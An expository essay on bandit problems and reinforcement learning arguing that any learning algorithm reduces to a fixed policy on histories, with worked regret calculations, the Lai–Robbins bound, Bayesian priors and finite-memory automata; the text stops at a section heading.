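# Learning Algorithms as Fixed Policies: What "Learning" Adds to a Claim of Competence

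## How a learning algorithm becomes a fixed policy

Reinforcement learning is the branch of computer science that studies agents that repeatedly act, observe the result and collect a reward. Textbooks usually divide such an agent into a policy, which picks the actions, and a separate learning algorithm, which changes the policy as rewards come in. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (2026) describes the learning algorithm as a set of rules for updating the policy.

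If the agent's rules for updating never change, its next action depends only on what has happened to it so far, plus perhaps some chance. The agent can therefore also be written as a single function from past experience to actions, which stays the same from the first step to the last. An agent improves when its function gives better actions for long pasts than for short ones.

This matters for a family of theorems that assume an agent does well at some range of tasks and conclude something about its internals, for example that it must contain a *world model*, an approximation of how the environment responds to actions. An author can assume either that the agent has a good policy or that it learns to do well. The second assumption sounds stronger, but we still need to check whether it is.

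### The terms

In the bandit problem, a player faces several slot-machine arms with unknown payoffs and pulls one per round. Lattimore and Szepesvári's *Bandit Algorithms* points out that, because the player cannot see the future, each choice can depend only on the *history*, the sequence of actions taken and observations (including rewards) received so far. A *policy* is a function from histories to actions, or to probabilities over actions. An *environment* is a function that takes a history ending in an action and returns the next reward or, outside bandit problems, any other observation.

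Write π(a | h) for the probability that the policy takes action a after history h, and e(o | h, a) for the probability that the environment then returns observation o. Every possible course of events gets a probability, which is a plain product:

P(a₀, o₁, a₁, o₂, …) = π(a₀ | h₀) · e(o₁ | h₀, a₀) · π(a₁ | h₁) · e(o₂ | h₁, a₁) · …

Here h₀ is the empty history and h₁ is (a₀, o₁). The product depends on the agent only through the factors π, so two agents with the same π generate each history with the same probability in any given environment, even if their internal workings differ.

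A *memoryless policy* depends only on the latest observation; Murphy (2000), in *A Survey of POMDP Solution Techniques*, also calls an agent with such a policy reactive. Other policies need more of the history, but a machine cannot reread an ever-growing record at every step, so it keeps a summary, the *agent state*. A fixed rule updates this state at each step from the old state, the last action and the new observation. Murphy's list of possible agent states includes a window of the last few observations, a recurrent neural network, and the *belief state*, a probability distribution over what the agent cannot see, computed from the history. *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) counts a neural network's weights, which are a kind of memory, as part of the agent state when the network keeps training while it runs.

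An *environment class* is the set of environments in which a single policy must do well. A policy's *regret* is how far it falls short of the best policy for its environment. If the best arm of a bandit wins with probability 0.8, the regret over n rounds is 0.8n minus the player's expected number of wins. A policy has a different regret in each environment, so getting a single score requires combining them, for instance by taking the worst case over the class or an average under some prior. A *competence premise* is a theorem's assumption that an agent performs well, stated without reference to the agent's internals. A typical one is that the agent's regret stays below a given bound in every environment of the class.

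The word "fixed" can mislead. *Delays in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) follows common usage in calling a policy "stationary" if it stays fixed over time. A stationary policy that looks only at the last observed state therefore always treats the same state the same way. A learner rewritten as a fixed policy is still not stationary in that sense, because only its function on whole histories stays fixed.

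### The reduction, step by step

An engineer might specify a learner in three parts. The starting state u₀ holds the initial weights, counters, learning rate and so on. The action rule α turns a state into an action. The update rule ψ turns the old state, the action and the new observation into a new state.

Before anything happens the state is u₀, so the first action is α(u₀). Suppose the agent takes action a₀ and observes o₁. The state is now ψ(u₀, a₀, o₁), and the second action is α(ψ(u₀, a₀, o₁)). Each further step wraps another ψ around the previous state. Writing S(h) for the state after history h, the whole process is:

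S(empty history) = u₀

S(h, then a and o) = ψ(S(h), a, o)

π(h) = α(S(h))

The last line is the policy, and its only input is h. The starting values and the two rules are constants in it, like the 2 and 3 in the function 2x + 3. This also holds for an algorithm that tunes its own learning rate, or even rewrites its own way of updating. Such an algorithm has more in its state, but a fixed ψ still updates that state.

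In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, Russell and Subramanian carry out this construction for computer programs. Their "architecture" is a fixed interpreter that takes a program, an internal state and a percept, and returns a new internal state and an action. So a program that starts from a given internal state implements exactly one function from percept sequences to actions.

Two-level definitions of a learning algorithm reduce to a single fixed policy in the same way. *Between Rate-Distortion Theory & Value Equivalence in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) treats a reinforcement-learning algorithm as a function that takes the history of all earlier episodes and returns a policy from states to actions. Because the full history up to the present includes the current state, the algorithm and the policy it returns can be combined into one function from that history to an action. *Performance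 analysis of a hybrid agent for quantum-accessible reinforcement learning* (2021) remarks that agents with the same initial policy and update rules can end up with different current policies because they observed different histories. In the combined description, these agents are the same function evaluated at different histories.

Some authors never treat the learning algorithm and the policy as separate levels. *Logarithmic Regret of Exploration in Average Reward Markov Decision Processes* (2025) defines a "learning algorithm" as a map from histories to probabilistic choices of actions. In *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Abel, Precup and colleagues define an agent the same way and write that "there is no real distinction between an agent and a policy".

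If a learner draws a fresh random number for every choice, the construction still works, with α returning probabilities instead of a single action. But a learner might draw a number once and use it for all its later choices, and that number is not in the history. *Gap Entropy and Almost Instance-Wise Optimal Best-Arm Identification* (2026) shows that an algorithm with an internal random seed can implement any system of history-dependent action probabilities. The reduction requires the converse, that every such algorithm can be described by a system of this kind, and the paper explicitly makes no claim about that.

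When actions and observations come from countable sets, the argument is short. Let P(s) be the probability of seed s, and let λ(a | h, s) be the probability that the learner with that seed takes action a after history h. Weight each seed by how well it fits the actions already in the history:

w(s, h) = P(s) · λ(a₀ | h₀, s) · λ(a₁ | h₁, s) · … up to the last action in h

Then set

π(a | h) = [ sum over s of w(s, h) · λ(a | h, s) ] ÷ [ sum over s of w(s, h) ]

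with integrals in place of sums if the seed is continuous. This is the ordinary conditional probability of the action given the history. The environment's factors are missing because they are the same for every seed and cancel, so one π serves for all environments. Multiply the values of π along any history, and each numerator cancels the next denominator. What remains is the probability with which the seeded learner would have taken those actions.

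For example, a player might flip a fair coin before the first round, then play arm 1 forever on heads and arm 2 forever on tails. As a policy, this player picks each arm with probability one half on the empty history and repeats its last action on every other history. This description leaves out the coin, but an observer could not tell the two versions apart.

A learner and its policy therefore have the same regret, and the same value of any other score that depends only on the probabilities of histories. Conversely, any policy counts as a learner whose agent state is the entire history and whose update rule appends the latest step. So learning to do well is equivalent to following a policy that does well, provided that "well" means the same in both cases.

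### A two-armed player in full

Suppose each of two arms either wins or loses when pulled. For each arm, the player computes (wins + 1)/(pulls + 2). It plays the arm with the higher value and breaks ties towards arm 1. Kumar and colleagues work through a game with two coins of unknown bias, where the same formula gives the probability of heads for someone who starts out thinking every bias is equally likely. The player learns by any everyday standard. Here are its first three choices.

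| History so far | Estimate for arm 1 | Estimate for arm 2 | Next choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1/2 | 1/2 | arm 1 (tie) |
| arm 1 won | 2/3 | 1/2 | arm 1 |
| arm 1 lost | 1/3 | 1/2 | arm 2 |
| arm 1 won, arm 1 won | 3/4 | 1/2 | arm 1 |
| arm 1 won, arm 1 lost | 1/2 | 1/2 | arm 1 (tie) |
| arm 1 lost, arm 2 won | 1/3 | 2/3 | arm 2 |
| arm 1 lost, arm 2 lost | 1/3 | 1/3 | arm 1 (tie) |

Without its two middle columns, the table is a *lookup-table policy*, an explicit list of histories with an action for each. It contains no counters and no formula. Someone who used the list to play three rounds would make the same choices as the learner, whatever the pair of arms.

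There are 21 possible histories of length two or less, but seven rows are enough because this player never produces the other fourteen. For example, it never opens with arm 2. Abel and colleagues call a history *realizable* if a given agent and environment can produce it together. The formula also gives an action for unrealizable histories (after a win on arm 2, the player would play arm 2 again), but this matters only if someone else makes the opening moves.

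The third and fifth rows show that the policy depends on more than the most recent outcome. Both histories end with a loss on arm 1, but the player switches in the third row and stays in the fifth because the counts there still include an earlier win.

We can also use the table to compute regret, here for a class of two environments. In environment A, arm 1 wins with probability 0.2 and arm 2 with probability 0.8; in environment B, these probabilities are reversed. In A, the learner wins the first round with probability 0.2, the second with probability 0.2 · 0.2 + 0.8 · 0.8 = 0.68, and the third, by a similar sum over the last four rows, with probability 0.584. Its expected number of wins is therefore 1.464. Always playing arm 2 would give 2.4, so the learner's regret is 0.936. In B, its regret is 0.144. A player who always chooses arm 2 has regret 0 in A and 1.8 in B. Averaged over the class,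 the learner's regret is 0.54, compared with 0.9 for a player who always chooses the same arm, whichever arm that is.

A player who flips a fair coin every round has regret 0.9 in both environments. The coin-flipper's average regret is much higher than the learner's, but its worst-case regret is slightly lower, because the learner's bias towards arm 1 increases its regret in A over three rounds. If a theorem required worst-case regret of at most 0.9 on this tiny class, the coin-flipper would qualify but the learner would not.

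### When the reduction holds

The construction used the same ψ at every step, so the update rule has to be fixed from the start. A fixed rule can still allow large changes to the system. Kumar and colleagues describe a system that predicts electricity prices. At the end of each month, it trains a new neural network from scratch on the preceding twelve months of data and uses it to predict the next month's prices. Although the network is replaced every month, the system is one fixed policy because its designer chose the schedule, the architecture and the training procedure in advance. If the designer reads a paper in June and switches to a different architecture, the system is no longer one fixed policy, because no function that anyone could have written down in January gives its predictions in July.

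The history must also contain everything the learner used. If the price predictor reads a news feed that isn't listed among its observations, the same recorded history can go with different predictions, and no function of that history will reproduce them. Adding the feed to the observations fixes this. The argument about random seeds also requires that the environment have no access to the seed except through the agent's actions. Suppose an opponent sees the coin flip that decides which arm the player will pull for life, and rigs that arm before the first pull. The environment's factors then differ from seed to seed and no longer cancel, and a list of action probabilities doesn't capture the link between the coin and the rigged arm.

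Finally, no outsider may edit the weights or counts midway. If an operator overwrites the two-armed player's counters after the second round, the last four rows of the table no longer determine the third choice. One can repair this by treating the edit as an observation, so that the history includes it and the policy has a response to it. One can also count the operator as part of the agent. This is legitimate, but a theorem's conclusion about the competent agent's internals then applies to the program and operator together, so the world model may be in the operator's head.

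### Training before deployment and adaptation during it

People say that a neural network "learned" a skill whether it acquired the skill in training or later, during use. The reduction treats these two cases differently, and where the history begins determines which case a skill falls under.

If the history begins at deployment, training is over before the first entry, and its results are constants of the policy, like u₀. The same weights give the same function whether they came from a year of training or a lucky guess. Adaptation during deployment, by contrast, is dependence on the history, and it appears in the function as different actions after different histories.

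The two-armed player can show both after the same training. Suppose it trains on two pulls, losing on arm 1 and winning on arm 2, which leaves estimates of 1/3 and 2/3. If the designer then freezes the counts, the deployed policy is "arm 2, always", regardless of the history. If the counts keep running, the deployed policy adapts. It also opens with arm 2, but three losses in a row lower that arm's estimate to 2/6, which ties it with arm 1, and the player returns to arm 1.

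The history can instead begin with the first training step. The weights are then agent state, the training data are part of the history, and all the training counts as adaptation. The two descriptions are consistent. If π is the policy from the first training step onwards and the learner simply continues after training, then for each history h, the deployed policy gives the action that π gives for the training history followed by h. Kumar and colleagues use this second description for a price predictor whose network keeps training as data arrive. They write that the network and its training procedure together induce the policy.

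A competence premise has to start from either the beginning of training or deployment, and neither is right in general. An agent that does well from deployment onward may have done terribly for most of its training, so a premise about the whole run would exclude it. Freezing the weights stops an agent's history from affecting its actions through weight updates, but the agent may still adapt if its network receives earlier inputs or carries an internal state forward.

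### What the reduction leaves open

A policy fixes behaviour and very little else, so many procedures can execute the same policy. *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits* (2023) reserves the word "algorithm" for the procedure. The player with the counting formula, a player with a long enough printed list, and a Bayesian who maintains a probability distribution over each arm's bias and plays the arm with the higher mean all make identical choices. Any competence premise true of one is therefore true of all three, and a theorem that assumes only competence cannot establish that the agent has counters, a list or beliefs in any sense that distinguishes the three.

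They do differ in size. The counting player stores two numbers per arm, while the list for n rounds has 2ⁿ − 1 rows, which is more than a billion by round 30. They also differ in memory. *Bellman-sufficient Information Complexity* (2026) notes that the full history always qualifies as a state, and that a smaller state is useful when the same step-by-step calculations still work with it. The counting player's state is small but unbounded, so a machine with a fixed number of memory states cannot keep exact counts forever. Kumar and colleagues observe that a running average of coin flips takes more and more memory to store exactly, because the number of possible averages grows with the number of flips.

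Limits on time and memory can determine whether any program implements a policy. Russell and Subramanian call a function "feasible" if some program on a given machine can compute its outputs in time to act on them. Their example is chess under tournament rules on a personal computer. A best possible function from positions and clock readings to moves exists, but a program that searched every line of play to the end would run out of time before it found the right move. The function it actually implements is therefore that of a player who loses on time. So a premise that some policy does well is weaker than a premise that an agent with a stated amount of memory and computing power does well. The extra strength comes from the limit on resources, whether or not anyone describes the agent as learning.

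The reduction also doesn't show how well the policy does in other environments. If arm 1 always wins, the two-armed player plays it in every round with zero regret, but so does a player who would have stuck to arm 1 through a thousand losses. No amount of data from that environment can distinguish the two players. A premise about a single environment therefore allows a policy that just happens to suit it, while requiring good performance across a class of environments rules out such policies.

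This assumes that "well" means the same in both phrases, but in practice it often does not. Kumar and colleagues compare two agents that are identical except that one takes only the first action for its first 10,000 steps and does very badly. Both earn the same long-run average reward, because no finite stretch of steps affects that average. If "learns to do well" means earning a high long-run average, it covers both agents. In this comparison, it assumes less than the premise that the agent does well from the first step, which excludes the slow one.

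## A bandit player that does not know the payoffs

The premise that a player is competent at a single bandit with known payoffs cannot exclude players who never learn. If arm 1 wins with probability 0.6 and arm 2 with probability 0.4, a player who always pulls arm 1 has zero regret, the lowest any policy can achieve.

One policy must now do well in both the original 60/40 bandit and a 40/60 bandit, which has the win rates swapped. Over T rounds, "always arm 1" has regret 0 in the first and 0.2T in the second.

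Every other policy that ignores its history has the same problem. If such a policy pulls arm 1 in round t with probability p_t, its regret is the sum of 0.2(1 − p_t) over all T rounds in the 60/40 bandit and the sum of 0.2p_t in the 40/60 bandit. The two sums add up to 0.2T, so at least one of them is 0.1T or more. A player who flips a fair coin every round has a regret of exactly 0.1T in both bandits. Over three rounds, the coin-flipper could still have lower worst-case regret than a learner, but the coin-flipper's regret keeps growing in proportion to T. If we require regret to grow more slowly than T in both bandits, we exclude every policy that ignores its history.

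A criterion that applies to a class of problems can therefore distinguish learners from players who ignore their history, but not from a lookup table that lists the learner's choices.

### The Lai–Robbins bound

In *Asymptotically Efficient Adaptive Allocation Rules*, Lai and Robbins (1985) ask how small regret can be for a player who must do well in every bandit of a large class. They start from a procedure that Robbins had proposed earlier. The player sets aside two sparse lists of rounds in advance, one for trying each arm, and in all other rounds pulls the arm with the higher average reward so far. In every bandit, the player's average reward then approaches that of the best arm. But if the player sets aside about √T of the T rounds for each arm, the worse arm gets at least about that many pulls, however clear the evidence against it.

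Lai and Robbins therefore assume a stronger condition, that for every bandit in the class and every power a > 0, the regret divided by Tᵃ goes to zero as T grows. Regret that grows like ln T meets this condition, but regret that grows like √T does not (for example, when a = 1/4). "Always arm 1" fails because its regret in the 40/60 bandit is 0.2T, which divided by √T is 0.2√T and keeps growing. "Always arm 2" fails in the 60/40 bandit for the same reason.

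From this premise they derive a lower bound on the regret R_T after T rounds. Let μ* be the win rate of the best arm and μ_j that of a worse arm j. In any bandit whose arms are not all equally good,

lim inf R_T / ln T ≥ sum over worse arms j of (μ* − μ_j) / I(μ_j, μ*)

The "lim inf" means that the ratio on the left cannot stay below the right-hand side by any fixed margin as T grows. For arms that either win or lose, the quantity I is

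I(q, p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which here measures how quickly pulls of an arm with win rate q show that its rate is not p. For q = 0.4 and p = 0.6, it is about 0.081. The gap between the arms is 0.2, so the bound is (0.2/0.081) ln T, or about 2.5 ln T. At a million rounds, this is roughly 34 lost wins, from about 170 pulls of the worse arm. These figures only give a sense of scale, because the theorem holds in the limit of large T and gives no bound at any particular T.

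The proof relies on what the player would do in a bandit other than the actual one. Suppose the arms really have rates 0.6 and 0.4, and the player pulls arm 2 only n times in T rounds. Compare this with a bandit in which arm 1 still has rate 0.6 but arm 2 has rate 0.61. Only pulls of arm 2 can tell these two apart. With n such pulls, the second bandit produces results typical of the first with a probability of roughly e^(−nI), where I = I(0.4, 0.61). When this happens, the player pulls arm 1 almost all the time and loses 0.01 per round, so the expected regret in the second bandit is at least roughly

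0.01 · T · e^(−nI)

By the premise, this must be small compared with Tᵃ for every a > 0, so n must be at least about (1 − a) ln T / I. The bound follows by letting a fall towards 0 and the rate fall from 0.61 towards 0.6.

So the player has to keep trying arm 2 in the 60/40 bandit because it would do badly in other bandits if it stopped. The argument would fail if we required low regret only in the 60/40 bandit.

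*Regret lower bounds and extended Upper Confidence Bounds policies* (Salomon, Audibert and El Alaoui, 2011) shows that no logarithmic lower bound holds in general under a weaker premise called Hannan consistency, which requires only that regret divided by T goes to zero in every bandit. The argument above suggests that this is because 0.01 · T · e^(−nI) then only has to be small compared with T, so n must go to infinity but can grow arbitrarily slowly. Hannan consistency still excludes every constant policy, so it is enough for ruling out players who never learn.

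Lai and Robbins construct a family of policies that satisfy the stronger premise and attain the bound. Each policy is a fixed function of the history. The player tries each arm once and then keeps track of a "leader", the arm with the highest average among those that have had at least a set share of the pulls. It considers the arms in rotation, pulling the arm under consideration if an optimistic estimate of that arm's rate is at least the leader's average, and pulling the leader otherwise. The optimistic estimate, called an *upper confidence bound*, moves closer to the arm's average as the arm gets more pulls and rises slowly while the player pulls other arms.

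Ren and Zhang (2024) report in *On Lai's Upper Confidence Bound in Multi-Armed Bandits* that later authors extended the lower bound to rewards whose distribution has an unknown form, to controlled Markov chains and to reinforcement learning.

### When regret can stay bounded

The bound of 2.5 ln T holds for the 60/40 bandit when the class contains all bandits with win-or-lose arms. If the class contains only the 60/40 and 40/60 bandits, regret need not grow with T.

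Lai and Robbins assume that a slightly higher rate than an arm's current one is always possible, and that the arms' rates can occur in any combination. But in the two-bandit class, arm 2 cannot be better than arm 1 when arm 1 has rate 0.6. A player who only pulls arm 1 will therefore find out whether that is the right choice, because arm 1 wins 60% of the time in one bandit and 40% in the other.

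We can work out the regret exactly. Suppose the player keeps a tally that starts at zero. The player adds one when arm 1 wins or arm 2 loses, since both are evidence for the 60/40 bandit, and subtracts one otherwise. The player pulls arm 1 when the tally is zero or positive and arm 2 when it is negative.

In the 60/40 bandit, the tally goes up with probability 0.6 whichever arm the player pulls, so it drifts upwards. The probability that it ever reaches −k is (2/3)ᵏ, and a tally that does reach −k spends five rounds there on average, counting later returns. The expected number of rounds with a negative tally, over an endless game, is

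5 · (2/3 + 4/9 + 8/27 + …) = 10

Each of these rounds adds 0.2 to the regret, so regret never exceeds 2. In the 40/60 bandit the tally drifts downwards, and the player also wrongly pulls arm 1 when the tally is exactly zero. This brings the expected number of wrong pulls to 15 and the regret to at most 3. If the player flips a coin when the tally is zero, regret stays below 2.5 in both bandits.

| Player | Regret in the 60/40 bandit | Regret in the 40/60 bandit |
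|---|---|---|
| Always arm 1 | 0 | 0.2T |
| Fair coin every round | 0.1T | 0.1T |
| Player that attains the Lai–Robbins bound | about 2.5 ln T | about 2.5 ln T |
| Tally, ties to arm 1 | at most 2 | at most 3 |
| Tally, ties by coin flip | at most 2.5 | at most 2.5 |

The tally player seems to beat the Lai–Robbins bound because it does not satisfy the bound's premise. Suppose arm 1 has rate 0.6 and arm 2 has rate 0.9. With probability 1/3 the tally never falls below zero, in which case the player never tries arm 2 and incurs regret of 0.3 in every round. Its expected regret in this bandit is therefore at least 0.1T. So whether this player "learns to do well" depends on the class of bandits. The player also needs unlimited memory for its tally.

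In *Bounded regret in stochastic multi-armed bandits*, Bubeck, Perchet and Rigollet (2013) prove a more general result for a player who knows the average payoffs of two arms but not which arm has which. If the payoffs differ by Δ, a simple policy has regret of at most Δ + 16/Δ, however long it plays. With Δ = 0.2 the bound is 80.2, far above the tally player's 3, but the result covers a wide range of reward distributions, including normal ones. They credit Lai and Robbins (1984) with first observing bounded regret in this setting.

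Bubeck and colleagues show that regret can grow without limit even when the class contains only two bandits. In both, arm 1 always pays 0. Arm 2 pays −Δ on average in one and +Δ in the other, with normally distributed noise. For any policy, the larger of the two regrets is at least ln(TΔ²/2)/(4Δ), which grows without limit as T increases. If arm 2 is the bad one, the player should stay on arm 1, but because arm 1 pays 0 in both bandits, playing it gives the player no information about which bandit it faces.

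Lattimore and Munos (2014), in *Bounded Regret for Finite-Armed Structured Bandits*, give a general result that regret can stay bounded if the best arm is also the best in every other possible environment where its average payoff is nearly the same. Pulling that arm then eventually shows that it is the best. They also prove something close to the converse, that logarithmic regret is unavoidable when knowing the best arm's average payoff is not enough to identify it as the best.

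The main example is a company that knows how well it does without advertising and decides each week whether to buy a kind of advertising with unknown returns. If the advertising is profitable, buying it confirms this and regret stays bounded. If it is unprofitable, not buying it provides no evidence of this, so a company that wants low regret in both cases has to try it again from time to time, forever.

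Independent arms can force regret to grow logarithmically even in a finite class. *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms* (2021) gives a version of the Lai–Robbins bound for arbitrary collections of reward distributions, including finite ones. Suppose each of two arms can have rate 0.4, 0.6 or 0.8, in any combination, which makes nine bandits. A player in the 60/40 bandit has to rule out a rate of 0.8 for arm 2. Since I(0.4, 0.8) is about 0.38, regret must grow at least like 0.52 ln T, although neither arm has a rate of 0.8. If we remove 0.8 from the list, a player who finds an arm with rate 0.6 knows that the other arm can't be better, and the bound disappears.

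### A prior turns the class into one environment

So far, the player has had to do well in each bandit separately. A Bayesian instead puts a prior probability on each bandit and asks for high expected reward averaged over that prior.

Suppose a machine flips a hidden coin when it is switched on, then behaves like the 60/40 bandit on heads or the 40/60 bandit on tails until it is switched off. A player who has read the manual knows everything about the machine except the result of the flip. Another player faces one of the two ordinary bandits and considers each equally likely. These players have the same problem, because any policy produces each history with the same probability in both cases, once we average over the second player's prior.

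The construction works for any class and any prior. Write e_θ for the environment labelled θ and P(θ | h) for the probability of θ after history h. Then define one new environment, ē, by

ē(o | h, a) = sum over θ of P(θ | h) · e_θ(o | h, a)

with an integral in place of the sum if θ is continuous. To compute P(θ | h), multiply the prior probability of θ by the probabilities that e_θ gives to the observations in h, then rescale so that the results add up to one. The policy's own action probabilities cancel, so ē is the same for every policy. This is the averaging that removed the learner's random seed when we turned a seeded learner into one policy, now applied to the environment. A policy's expected reward in ē equals its expected reward averaged over the class.

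In their game with two coins of unknown bias, Kumar and colleagues use probabilities to represent the designer's uncertainty. The environment's probability of heads after any history is the average bias given that history. With a uniform prior, this gives the counting formula that the two-armed player used earlier.

The new environment is one that we know completely but cannot fully see. Researchers call this a *partially observable Markov decision process*, or POMDP. It has a hidden state that can change from step to step, and the agent receives observations that depend on the state only by chance. Murphy explains that an agent who knows such an environment can act optimally by keeping a belief state and updating it with Bayes' rule. After action a and observation o, the new belief in hidden state x is

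b′(x) ∝ P(o | x, a) · [ sum over earlier states x₀ of P(x | x₀, a) · b(x₀) ]

In our case the hidden state is θ, the label of the environment. Because θ never changes, the bracket reduces to b(θ), leaving the usual formula for learning about an unknown parameter from data.

In the two-bandit class with equal prior probabilities, the belief state is a single number, the odds in favour of the 60/40 bandit. Each observation multiplies these odds by 3/2 or 2/3, so they equal (3/2) to the power of the tally. The tally player therefore always pulls the arm more likely to be better. Feldman (1962), in *Contributions to the "Two-Armed Bandit" Problem*, proved that this policy is optimal for any number of rounds and any prior over which arm has which of two known distributions.

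The tally player never has to give up a likely win to learn more, because its tally moves in the same way whichever arm it pulls. With other pairs of bandits, the arm that looks better now may not be the right choice. Kelley's *A Note on the Bernoulli Two-Armed Bandit Problem* (1974) considers a prior on any two pairs of win rates and determines exactly when the *myopic* policy, which always maximises the chance of winning the next round, is optimal. Chen, Lin and Zhang's *A Confirmation of a Conjecture on the Feldman's Two-armed Bandit Problem* (2022) does the same for Feldman's problem with general reward distributions and utility functions. It uses this result to prove that, with win-or-lose arms, the myopic policy is at least as likely as any other policy to reach any given number of wins.

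### Why the optimal policy explores

Myopic play can fail even with two pulls. Suppose arm 1 is known to win with probability 0.55, while arm 2's win rate is unknown, with a uniform prior between 0 and 1. Before any pulls, arm 2 wins with probability 0.5, so a myopic player pulls arm 1. That pull reveals nothing about arm 2, so the player pulls arm 1 again, for an expected total of 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.10 wins.

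Another player tries arm 2 first. It wins half the time, which raises its estimate of arm 2 to 2/3, and it stays there. The other half of the time it loses, its estimate falls to 1/3, and it moves to arm 1. The expected total is

0.5 + 0.5 · (2/3) + 0.5 · 0.55 ≈ 1.108

Trying arm 2 lowers expected wins by 0.05 in the first round and raises them by about 0.058 in the second, because after a win the player has a better option than arm 1. So the optimal policy explores without a curiosity bonus or a separate learning rule. It is a fixed function that selects arm 2 on the empty history, arm 2 after a win and arm 1 after a loss.

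With two pulls, exploring is worthwhile only if arm 1's rate is below 5/9, or about 0.556. With three pulls, the limit rises to 13/22, or about 0.591, because the player has more time to use what it finds out. Under some priors, an optimal player never explores.

These calculations work backwards from the last round. For each possible belief state, the player finds the best final action, then uses those values to find the best action one round earlier, and so on. Richard Bellman applied this method, dynamic programming, to bandit problems in 1956. John Gittins later found a shortcut for players who discount future rewards at a constant rate and face independent arms. For each arm separately, the player computes the win rate at which a known arm would be equally attractive, then pulls the arm with the highest such rate. Michael Duff's 2002 thesis dealt with environments that also have a visible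 state, such as a position on a map, and unknown probabilities of moving between states. The planner treats the visible state and the belief about those probabilities as one larger state, an approach known as *Bayes-adaptive* planning.

Murphy wrote in 2000 that the time needed to compute exact values over belief states grew doubly exponentially with the number of steps ahead, and that computers could only solve problems with a few dozen hidden states. One shortcut he lists computes the value of each action as if the hidden state would be revealed right afterwards. In the two-pull example, a player using this shortcut would expect to know arm 2's rate by the second round whatever it did in the first, so it would have no reason to try arm 2. Murphy points out that such methods never take an action to gather information.

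### An average over the class and a guarantee for each member

Under a prior, learning which environment one is in is the same as estimating the hidden state of one known environment. A theorem that assumes an agent does well on average under a given prior therefore assumes competence in a single environment, ē. Calling the agent's behaviour "learning" adds nothing to that assumption.

A guarantee for each member of the class does not reduce to a score in ē. With equal prior probabilities, the tally player that breaks ties towards arm 1 and the one that breaks them by coin flip are both optimal in ē, and the average regret of both approaches 2.5. No score that depends only on expected reward in ē can distinguish them, even though the first has a worst-case regret of up to 3 and the second only up to 2.5.

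For a finite class of environments, low average regret guarantees fairly low regret in every environment whose prior probability is not too small. Regret is never negative, so if an environment has prior probability 0.1, a policy's regret there is at most ten times its average regret. This argument fails when the prior is spread over a continuous range. Under a uniform prior on win rates, any single rate has probability zero, so the average does not limit a policy's regret at that rate.

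Discounting can make the two criteria differ much more. The game with the known arm of rate 0.55 and the unknown arm can also go on forever, with each round counting half as much as the one before. All later rounds together then count exactly as much as the first, so the two-pull calculation still applies. Trying arm 2 first is worth at least 1.108, compared with 1.10 for always pulling arm 1.

If the first pull loses, the player estimates arm 2's rate at 1/3. Even if one more pull would reveal the true rate exactly, trying arm 2 again would be worth only about 0.91, while arm 1 is worth 1.10. The player switches to arm 1 and never goes back, because pulling arm 1 gives it no more information about arm 2.

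This policy is optimal under the prior. But if arm 2 wins with probability 0.8, the player has a 0.2 probability of losing its first pull, and if it does, it gives up an average of 0.25 wins in every later round. Its expected undiscounted regret is therefore at least 0.05 for every round after the first, so it grows in proportion to T. The same happens for every rate of arm 2 above 0.55 and below 1, and the prior gives that range a probability of 45%. This growth barely affects the player's objective, which gives almost no weight to rounds in the distant future, but it means the policy does not satisfy the premise that Lai and Robbins use.

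A single policy can also do well by both standards. Lai, in *Adaptive Treatment Allocation and the Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, showed that certain rules based on upper confidence bounds are asymptotically optimal both on average under a prior and for fixed unknown payoffs. But optimality under a prior does not in general imply low regret in every environment, so if a theorem about Bayes-optimal agents depends on low regret in every environment, that must be assumed separately or proved.

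## A bandit player with a limited number of memory states

The tally player needs unlimited memory, and so do Lai and Robbins's policies, which rely on counts of pulls and wins. A real machine has fixed memory, so suppose a player's agent state can take only m values, which fit into log₂ m bits (rounded up). The rules for choosing an arm and updating the state are the same in every round, though they may use fresh random numbers. Such a player is a *finite automaton*, and the m values are its *memory states*. How many memory states does it need for its regret to grow more slowly than T in every bandit of a class?

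### Stay after a win, switch after a loss

In the 1950s the statistician Herbert Robbins proposed a rule with only two memory states, one for each arm. The player pulls the same arm again after a win and switches after a loss. Statisticians later studied this rule, which they called "play the winner," for use in drug trials, where it might put fewer patients on the worse treatment.

In the 60/40 bandit, a player who has just pulled arm 1 wins and stays there with probability 0.6. A player who has just pulled arm 2 loses and moves to arm 1, also with probability 0.6. So from the second round on, the player pulls arm 1 with probability 0.6 whatever it did before, and its chance of winning is

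0.6 · 0.6 + 0.4 · 0.4 = 0.52

Always pulling arm 1 would win with probability 0.6, so regret grows by 0.08 per round. Regret grows at the same rate in the 40/60 bandit, where the arms are swapped.

A player that ignores its history has regret of at least 0.1T in one of the two bandits, so this player benefits from its single bit. But it fails the criterion because it returns to the worse arm as often after a million rounds as after ten.

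### Tsetlin's automata

*The Two-Armed-Bandit Problem With Time-Invariant Finite Memory* (Cover and Hellman, 1970) describes a series of Russian papers that followed M. L. Tsetlin's work of 1961 and used finite automata as models of learning. In Tsetlin's best-known design, each arm has n states, numbered by depth. A win moves the player one state deeper, unless it is already at depth n. A loss moves it one state back, or from depth 1 to depth 1 of the other arm. With n = 1, this is Robbins's rule.

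The design is also the tally player with a limit on the tally. Tallies from 0 to n − 1 are the depths of arm 1, and tallies from −1 to −n are the depths of arm 2. In the 60/40 bandit the tally goes up with probability 0.6 and down with probability 0.4. In the long run it must cross from one value to the next as often as it crosses back, so the player spends 1.5 times as many rounds at each value as at the value just below. Each tally for arm 1 lies n places above a tally for arm 2. The player therefore pulls arm 1 1.5ⁿ times as often as arm 2, and the share of pulls that go to the worse arm is

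1 / (1.5ⁿ + 1)

This is 40% with two states, 11.6% with ten and 1.7% with twenty.

Extra states help much less when both arms usually lose. If the arms win with probabilities 0.4 and 0.2, the automaton keeps drifting back to depth 1 and switching. It never gives more than three quarters of its pulls to the better arm, however large n is. V. Y. Krylov's 1963 variant fixes this by flipping a fair coin after every loss and treating the loss as a win if the coin lands heads. The two arms then move the automaton as if they won with probabilities 0.7 and 0.6, and the better arm's share of pulls approaches one as n grows.

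### The best that m states can do

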